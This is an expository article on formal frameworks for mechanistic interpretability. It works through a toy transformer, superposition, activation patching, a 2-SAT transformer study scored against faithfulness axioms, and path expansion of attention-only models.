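# Formal frameworks for mechanistic interpretability of transformers

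## The transformer as a set of equations

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs in terms of the network's internal parts. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function does well on a body of examples. Because nobody picks the individual values, a company can have every weight of a network that writes good software and still be unable to say how the network does it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this research with behavioural evaluation, which studies only the network's inputs and outputs.

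Most of the work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have described transformers as computer programs and analyzed them using matrix algebra, group theory, geometry, causal models and formal proofs. All of these approaches start from the same few equations.

### From tokens to logits

A language model takes a text and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are "decoder-only", meaning that a single stack of layers predicts each token from the tokens before it.

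This example uses a made-up transformer with a vocabulary of three words, one layer, and vectors of two numbers. When it receives "Dogs chase", it should give "cats" the highest logit. The weights are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic short. Real models learn their weights in training and use vectors of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers.

The first step is a table lookup. Each token has an embedding, a vector that stands for it:

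- dogs: (1, 0)
- cats: (−1, 0)
- chase: (0, 1)

These vectors start off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. If the columns of a matrix $H$ are the residual-stream vectors, one column per token, then one layer performs two updates:

$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H'' = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H')$$

Ladner and Althoff (2026) use this form in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They concede that it simplifies the most advanced models, though it fits most model families with public designs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers exchange information.

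Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses three weight matrices to turn a residual-stream vector $x$ into a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including it, and divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$. The layer sums its heads' outputs and adds the sum to the residual stream.

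In the toy model, let

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query at "chase" is (2, 0). Its dot product with the key of "Dogs", (1, 0), is 2, and its dot product with the key of "chase", (0, 1), is 0. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The value of "Dogs" is (1, 0) and the value of "chase" is (0, 0), so the head adds (0.80, 0) to the vector at "chase". That vector is now (0.80, 1) and depends on the previous word for the first time.

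The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The non-linear function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. A classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each coordinate of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. Without $\sigma$, the MLP's two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. A real MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The toy model has a single neuron, which computes ReLU($h_1 + 2h_2 - 2$) and adds its value to both coordinates. At "chase" the neuron's value is 0.80 + 2 − 2 = 0.80, and the vector becomes (1.61, 1.80) after rounding. If the sentence had begun with "Cats", the sum inside the ReLU would have been −0.20 and the neuron's value would have been zero.

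The last component is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary word. A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. With the rows (1, 1) for "cats", (−1, 1) for "dogs" and (2, −1) for "chase", the logits are 3.41, 0.20 and 1.41. Another softmax turns them into probabilities of 85%, 3% and 12%, so the model predicts "cats".

Because components only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding, the head's output and the MLP's output, and each logit is the sum of their contributions. For "cats" the three contributions are 1.00, 0.80 and 1.61. For "dogs" they are 1.00, −0.80 and 0. The embedding of "chase" therefore contributes equally to both logits, while the head and the MLP each raise the logit for "cats" by about 1.6 relative to "dogs". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended this decomposition to whole paths through a network,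 a technique called path expansion.

The toy model has no signal for word order and no layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors before each component uses them. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, most of this step merges into the neighbouring matrices and leaves only a change of scale. That scale varies from input to input, so the additive picture is an approximation in real models. Newer designs also change the components. In Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share keys and values, and each neuron multiplies two signals instead of using one, as a classic neuron does.

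### Why a list of weights is not an explanation

The toy model has 35 parameters, and anyone with a calculator can check every step. In a model with billions of parameters, each step is still simple arithmetic, but following the steps would not explain why the model gives one word a higher probability than another. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that researchers have a complete description of such networks and still cannot say how one tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. In their view, researchers lack an "intermediate language" good enough that a programmer could use it to write a powerful network directly, with no training. They were not sure that one exists. A network that encodes a great many separate facts about a complicated world may have no short description, and this doubt applies to the whole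 field.

Another problem is that the individual numbers are partly arbitrary. If we rotate every vector in the toy's residual stream by 45 degrees and adjust the matrices to match, the embedding of "dogs" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and nearly every weight changes, but all the logits stay exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that its coordinate axes have no special significance. In the MLP, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron does.

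One sentence can explain the toy model. The head copies the identity of the subject to the position of the verb, where it pushes the prediction towards the other animal, and the neuron strengthens this effect if the subject is "dogs". This explanation identifies the parts, what each one computes, and how they combine to produce the output. It remains true after the rotation, even though the list of weights changes.

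### Features and superposition

The sentence relies on "the identity of the subject", a unit that appears nowhere in the weights. Researchers call this kind of unit a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors that the network computes on a given input). In the toy example, the feature lies along the first axis, with dogs on the positive side and cats on the negative. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that pushing the activations along the direction must change the behaviour associated with the property.

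The linear representation hypothesis says that features are directions. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum of all the $x_i w_i$, and a dot product with $w_i$ recovers the strength, at least roughly. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that we should expect linear features because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. A neuron can therefore pick up a linear feature in one step, while a nonlinear one would take several layers to extract.

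The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, and it has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features, and it is hard to see what could refute it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset.

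Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A network can still store a third feature if it tolerates some overlap, and this is superposition: more features than dimensions. For three features that are equally important and equally rare, Elhage and Hume's group found that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

```
 w2
   \
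    \
     o------ w1
    /
   /
 w3
```

In coordinates, $w_1$ = (1, 0), $w_2$ = (−0.50, 0.87) and $w_3$ = (−0.50, −0.87). The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, and here it is −0.50 for every pair. With the three directions as the columns of a matrix $W$, all the dot products fit into one table, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix:

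$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two readings are false, but a ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, so the recovery is perfect. If the second feature is also present at the same strength, the vector becomes (0.50, 0.87), the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the ReLU both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are present at that strength, their directions cancel, the vector is (0, 0), and none of the features can be recovered.

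So the scheme is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently present on 5% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs, but this rises to half if each is present on 50%. The scheme depends just as much on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues show that in a purely linear version of the model, the penalty for interference always outweighs the gain from an extra feature, so storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than the triangle suggests, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

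Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers first train a second, sparse network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) to separate the features. It is still a contested hypothesis about large language models. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its original evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also revisit the case for studying neurons directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

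### Circuits, ablation and patching

Features describe what a network represents at one place. To describe how these places work together, researchers draw the network as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In the toy model, the claimed circuit runs from the embedding of "Dogs" through the head to the logits, with a side branch through the neuron.

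A researcher tests such a claim by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes an activation, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over a dataset. The average is slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning to the network. Patching replaces the activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching, because two well-chosen prompts differ in one respect and hold everything else fixed. These are the toy's logits after several interventions at the position of "chase":

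| Input and intervention | cats | dogs | chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs chase", no change | 3.41 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| "Dogs chase", head output set to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| "Dogs chase", head output from "Cats chase" | 0.80 | 1.20 | −1.39 |
| "Dogs chase", MLP output from "Cats chase" | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| "Cats chase", no change | 0.80 | 1.20 | −1.39 |
| "Cats chase", MLP output from "Dogs chase" | 2.41 | 1.20 | −0.59 |

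Ablating the head produces a tie between "cats" and "dogs", which shows that the head matters but not what it carries. Patching it flips the answer to "dogs", so the head carries the identity of the subject. The table also shows that the MLP's share of the gap between "cats" and "dogs" depends on the head's output, since that share disappears when the head is ablated. The earlier calculation, which gave the head and the MLP equal shares, missed this dependence.

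Patching the MLP output from the "Cats" run into the "Dogs" run leaves the prediction at "cats", so the MLP's normal output is not necessary for that answer. Patching the "Dogs" output into the "Cats" run changes the prediction to "cats", so the same output is sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions of patching answer different questions and that neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, knocking them out one at a time does not reveal the role of either. Patching also cannot show how the model processes what the two prompts share. Both prompts here contain the word "chase", so no patch between them can show how the model recognises a verb.

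This was easy because the toy's explanation was built in. For a trained network, "the head copies the subject" is a guess in words loose enough to fit almost any measurement. A formal framework makes the claim precise. It fixes a language for the parts, so that "copies" might mean that a certain product of matrices is close to the identity. It gives a rule for combining the parts, such as addition in the residual stream, so that anyone can work out what the whole should do. It also provides a test that the claim can fail, which compares the logits the explanation implies after a particular patch with the logits the network produces. The explanation's faithfulness is how closely the two agree.

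## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

One sentence was enough to explain the toy model because somebody had picked its weights to fit that sentence. With a trained network, two researchers can disagree about whether the same sentence explains anything. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability loosely, as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Other researchers have written stricter definitions, with conditions that an explanation can fail to meet. A small transformer that solves logic puzzles is a good test case for them.

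### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula joins clauses with "and" (∧), and each clause joins two literals with "or" (∨). A literal is a variable or its negation (¬). The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$ is satisfiable because setting $x_1$ to true makes both clauses true. The formula $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_0 \lor \lnot x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot x_1)$ is unsatisfiable because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false.

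In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables are satisfiable. Each input is a string of tokens ending in a colon, after which the model should output "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. The residual stream has 128 dimensions and each MLP has 512 neurons. The trained model classifies 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

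They claim that the model parses the formula and then tries out assignments. The first layer combines the two literals of each clause into one vector, at the position of the second literal. In the second layer, certain MLP neurons activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. The model answers "s" if any of these neurons is active. This brute-force method is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

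The evidence for parsing comes from attention. In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mostly to itself and to its partner, and in the second layer the heads attend mostly to these second-literal positions. The evidence for the rest comes from the logits for "s" and "u", which are almost exact negatives of each other, so one number determines the answer. The vector that enters the second MLP always lowers the "s" logit, so any "s" answer has to come from the MLP. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a real effect on that logit, and all of them raise it.

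Palumbo and colleagues described what these 34 neurons compute in two ways. Let φ[TTFFF] mean that the formula is true when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are true and the other variables are false. In the disjunction version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. Neuron 36, for example, has only φ[TTFFF] on its list. But some neurons become less active when another assignment also satisfies the formula, so the second version uses small decision trees, which can also require that an assignment not satisfy it. In the tree version, neuron 36 is active if φ[TTFFF] holds and φ[FTFTF] does not.

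### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and leaves out the surrounding system of prompts, sampling methods and tools. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote beforehand therefore doesn't qualify. The 2-SAT explanation is clearly model-level, since it concerns a single logit.

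An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. Saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk gives a causal explanation, but not an ontic one, because the aether isn't real. The "clause vectors" in the 2-SAT model could be a similar fiction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing it must be able to mislead the network. The clause vectors do well on these tests. Palumbo and colleagues could read every clause in the test set correctly from its vector. When they replaced each clause's vector with a standard vector for that clause, the model's answer changed on about 4.2% of formulas. This rose to 5.8% when they also made 1% of the clauses wrong, so wrong clauses do mislead the model at least some of the time.

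A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. It cannot rest on a correlation (ice cream sells better on days with shark attacks), a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated). By this standard, "the model answers correctly because training rewarded correct answers" does not count as an explanation. The 2-SAT explanation only partly meets the standard, because Palumbo and colleagues fitted the decision trees to recorded activations. The trees therefore describe when a neuron is active but not how the weights make it active. Palumbo and colleagues do show how a neuron *could* check an assignment, by giving a large negative weight to every clause the assignment breaks, so that a single broken clause silences the neuron.

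A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, a single formula could refute the claim that neuron 36's activation rises above 0.5 exactly when φ[TTFFF] holds and φ[FTFTF] does not. The claim that "some neurons detect satisfiability" is too vague to be refuted.

These conditions determine what kind of explanation is being given. To describe how well an explanation fits the network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two notions of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's own. The difference matters because different algorithms can solve the same task. For example, a textbook method for 2-SAT rewrites "$x_0$ or $x_1$" as "if $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ must be true" and follows chains of such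 implications until it finds a contradiction or has none left to follow. It always gives the same answer as trying all 32 assignments, but computes it differently.

A good explanation must also have merits other than faithfulness. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a full record of the computation on one input is exact but explains almost nothing, like the list of weights.

### Choosing between explanations

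Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these merits from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. They give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation assigns high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it, and usefulness in practical tasks also counts as fruitfulness. The idea of being hard to vary comes from David Deutsch. An explanation $E$ of data $x$ has this virtue if it is at a local maximum of

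$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. No small edit can then improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. The trees for the 2-SAT neurons come close in one respect. Palumbo and colleagues limited them to four end points each, and larger trees predicted the neurons hardly any better.

The formula cannot settle many disputes yet, because nobody has agreed on how to define $k$. It could be the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity among the open problems. They also rate current methods on each virtue, and circuits do badly on unification, the virtue of explaining many behaviours with the same parts. The 2-SAT explanation has this limitation too, since it covers one task in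 one network.

### The axioms and their scores

Palumbo and colleagues make faithfulness measurable. They divide the network into components and the explanation into the same number of steps. The 2-SAT model's three components are the first layer, the second layer up to its MLP neurons, and the rest of the model. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component $i$ into the explanation's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. For instance, $\alpha_1$ picks the clause whose standard vector is closest to the vector at each second literal, while $\alpha_2$ marks each of the 34 neurons as true if its activation is above 0.5.

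Let $t(x)$ be the network's answer on input $x$. Let $T_i$ be its first $i$ components run in order, and $R_i$ everything after them. Let $h_i$ be step $i$ of the explanation, and $H_i$ its first $i$ steps. The axioms state that these equations hold, at every $i$, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

- **Prefix equivalence:** $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x))$. If we run the explanation from the start, we get the symbols that we would read off the network.
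- **Component equivalence:** $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$. A single step gives the right symbols if we start it from the network's actual state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x))))$. The answer stays the same if the explanation replaces everything up to component $i$.
- **Component replaceability:** $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))$. The answer stays the same if the explanation replaces only component $i$.

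The equivalence axioms therefore compare internal states, and the replaceability axioms compare answers. The table gives the error ε for each, as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

| Axiom | First layer | Neurons, trees | Neurons, disjunctions | Output, trees | Output, disjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
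| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The parser's 0.004% error corresponds to no mistakes on the test set, but only if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If order matters, the error rises to 84.9%. Ignoring order is reasonable because order doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second layer. But the score clearly depends on which symbols the researcher treats as equal.

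The 18.2% overstates how often individual trees are wrong, because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, each tree would be wrong about 0.6% of the time.

The translation back to activations has a more serious problem. To get the low replaceability errors, Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, although they count anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the error rises to 24.9% for the trees and 13.5% for the disjunctions, probably because the real neurons are often only moderately active and several have to raise the logit together. The "or" in the explanation is an idealisation, because the network adds up graded contributions.

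The prefix axioms are included because small errors can add up across components. If each component has error $\epsilon_0$, the best general guarantee after $i$ components is an error of at most $i\epsilon_0$, so at 1% per component the bound reaches 100% after a hundred components. To show the effect, the team introduced errors into 1% of the parser's clauses. The later steps' component scores did not change, but prefix equivalence rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the output.

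### Why matching outputs is not enough

The disjunction version is the better explanation when judged by answers alone, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3%, but it is clearly worse when judged by the neurons, with an error of 30.9% against 18.2%.

The published lists of conditions show how this can happen. Together, the 34 disjunctions include all 32 assignments, so the disjunction version outputs "s" exactly when a formula is satisfiable. It is therefore a correct 2-SAT solver, and its output differs from the model's only when the model is wrong. Any other correct solver, including the one that follows chains of implications, would match the model's outputs equally well. The tree version has no condition that becomes true when TFTFF or TTTFT is the only satisfying assignment, so it gets those formulas wrong, even though it describes the neurons better.

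Interventions do not always solve this problem. Palumbo and colleagues describe a network that uses $1/x$ where the explanation uses $x$. The two carry the same information, so tests that swap internal values and compare only outputs cannot distinguish them. Prefix equivalence can, provided that the translations $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are linear, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve $1/x$. If $\alpha$ can be any function, a researcher can choose one that takes the reciprocal, and the wrong explanation passes. Causal abstraction, which matches networks to algorithms by intervention, also depends on limiting which translations are allowed.

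### Compositional interpretability

The axioms take the division into components as given, and they do not measure whether a person can understand the result. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use category theory to try to include both the division and its understandability in the definition. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for chaining arrows. Here the objects are types of data and the arrows are processes. A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves the chaining.

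They separate a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax $S$ is a wiring diagram $D$ made of boxes and wires. The semantics $C$ contains the actual functions, such as particular matrices, and a functor written $\cdot$ assigns a function to every box. An interpretation then has two parts. $I_S$ gives each box a human-readable explanation on the basis of its place in the diagram, and $I_C$ explains a function on the basis of what it does. The two must agree:

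$$I_S = I_C \circ [[\cdot]]$$

Mathematicians say such a diagram "commutes", because both routes from the boxes to the explanations give the same explanation. In the 2-SAT model, we might label the first layer "parser" after looking at a plot of its attention. The condition fails if the layer actually does something else. Describing the whole network as "a satisfiability checker" has the opposite fault, because it gets the function right but ignores how the network's parts are connected.

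Agreement alone is too easy to satisfy, since "a mathematical function" correctly describes every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, up to a tolerance. They argue that reconstructing the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstructions are exact, but with a tolerance, errors can build up from box to box, as they did in the 2-SAT experiment with wrong clauses.

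To choose between interpretations that qualify, they use description length, measured in bits:

$$L([[D]]) = L(I_S(D)) + L([[D]] \mid I_S(D))$$

The first term is the length of the explanation, which they call complexity. The second measures faithfulness as the amount of correction needed to turn the explanation back into the network's exact function, so less correction means a more faithful explanation. They fix how much error is acceptable and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, rather than minimising the sum of the two terms.

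For the 2-SAT model, the better explanation depends on the limit we set on errors. The tree conditions mention assignments 63 times in total and the disjunctions 57 times, so the disjunctions are slightly shorter. If we allow errors at the neurons on at most 20% of formulas, only the trees qualify. If we judge only the final answers, the disjunctions are both shorter and more accurate.

Gauderis and colleagues work through a made-up linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They count 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire. As a single matrix with 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into boxes, with the colour part taking input from the animal part, reduces the total to 1,824 bits. Removing that connection, which the classifier does not need, reduces it to 1,744 bits and leaves two separate mechanisms.

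These numbers measure only the network's structure. A shorter diagram can still contain parts that people find harder to understand, so it improves the explanation only if the bits saved outweigh the added difficulty of interpretation. A code that gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier can guarantee this, but choosing one assumes that we know what people find easy. The paper does not test the framework on a trained transformer.

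### True descriptions and useful tools

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe a network that generalises well contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that research succeeds to the extent that it uncovers this explanation. They support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. A theory that keeps making correct new predictions is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Likewise, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and whose representations pass Harding's tests, is probably close to what the network does.

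This is a good reason to trust explanations that pass strict internal tests, but a much weaker reason to think that only one explanation is correct. Two descriptions can both be accurate at different levels of detail, and even a very small network can have several explanations that pass the same tests.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different goals to favour different decompositions, and they reject the search for a single true one. Similarly, a biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism or explain the firing itself through ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on choices the researcher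 makes. This is a failure if there is one true set of features, but it may be harmless if several levels of detail are useful.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on its intended use, since a crude intervention needs less precision than a safety guarantee. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". The 2-SAT model shows what a purely practical standard can miss. The disjunction version predicts answers about as well as possible, but anyone who wanted to edit neuron 36 would need the trees.

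Williams and colleagues also argue that philosophers can help the field with its concepts, and their best example is the word "feature". Researchers use it both for a property of the input and for the internal vector that stands for that property. In the 2-SAT model, the clause is the property and the activations at the second literal are the vector. Calling both "features" makes it easy to confuse which clauses the model represents with where and how it stores them.

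Some of the disagreement is only about words, and changing the labels would not change the result of any experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field's focus on models instead of whole systems is a historical accident, and that work outside their definition can be just as valuable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many researchers now count probing (training a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations) as mechanistic, although probing is older than the field.

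Other disagreements change what counts as success. The trees explain the 2-SAT model better than the disjunctions if an explanation has to match the model's internal states, but not if it only has to match the answers. If there is one true decomposition, finding a second good one means that something is still wrong. If people have to be able to understand an explanation, success depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such networks. They state the conjecture without arguing for it. If it is false, the shortest accurate explanation of a large model could be one that nobody understands.

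## Attention-only transformers written as a sum of paths

An attention-only transformer is a transformer without MLPs. If we also leave out layer normalisation, the softmax inside each head is the only non-linear step, and matrix algebra can describe nearly everything else. In their 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues trained such models with zero, one and two layers. They then multiplied out the weights to get a sum of terms, each linking the input tokens to the output logits.

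### One layer

Let $t_i$ be the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Its embedding is $W_E t_i$. Let $A^h_{ij}$ be the weight with which head $h$ at position $i$ attends to position $j$. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns the total into logits:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j\Big)$$

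Multiplying out the bracket gives the path expansion:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and in a model with no layers it is the whole model. Every other term is a path through one head. The attention weights come from a separate product of matrices:

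$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_E\big)\, t_j \,/\, \sqrt{d}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the head's dimension, and the formula omits word-order signals. Each head therefore reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key (QK) circuit, in the softmax, gives the score for one token attending to another. The output-value (OV) circuit, in the path expansion, gives an attended token's effect on every logit.

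We can read both tables for the three-word toy model, with its neuron removed. This is what its head does at the word "chase":

| Attended token | Score | Effect on "cats" | Effect on "dogs" | Effect on "chase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| cats | −2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| chase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In "Dogs chase", the head attends to "dogs" with a weight of 0.80, so it adds 0.80 to the logit for "cats". Elhage and colleagues call this pattern of an earlier token, the current token and the next token a skip-trigram. Their trained models contain many skip-trigrams, including one that links "Israel", any amount of text, "K" and "nes", because Israel's parliament is called the Knesset.

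The split into two tables also forces errors. Suppose a head learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit has only one column for "keep", so that column has to raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but this only scales the column. The head must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, though they did not measure how much these errors worsened the model's predictions.

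Most heads in their one-layer models copy: if a head attends to a token, it raises that token's own logit. They looked for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a combination of tokens that the circuit turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. (The toy head pushes towards the other animal, and its eigenvalues are −2, 0 and 0.) The test can go wrong, however. Take this OV circuit for a vocabulary of two tokens:

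$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand such a model as one understands a huge linear regression or a large database. No algorithm remains hidden, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind. The explanation is as faithful as possible but far from simple.

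### Weights that can change without any effect

The tables never use a head's four matrices separately. They use only the products $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If we pick any invertible matrix $R$, replace $W_K$ with $RW_K$ and replace $W_Q$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$, the first product stays the same:

$$\big((R^{-1})^\top W_Q\big)^\top R W_K = W_Q^\top R^{-1} R\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

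For the toy head, let

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrices are

$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q'^\top W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

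The query at "chase" changes from (2, 0) to (2, −2), and the key of "chase" changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), but the scores are still 2 for "dogs" and 0 for "chase". Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $SW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S^{-1}$ leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged for any invertible $S$. A single number in a key or value vector therefore means nothing by itself, because training could just as well have produced a different one.

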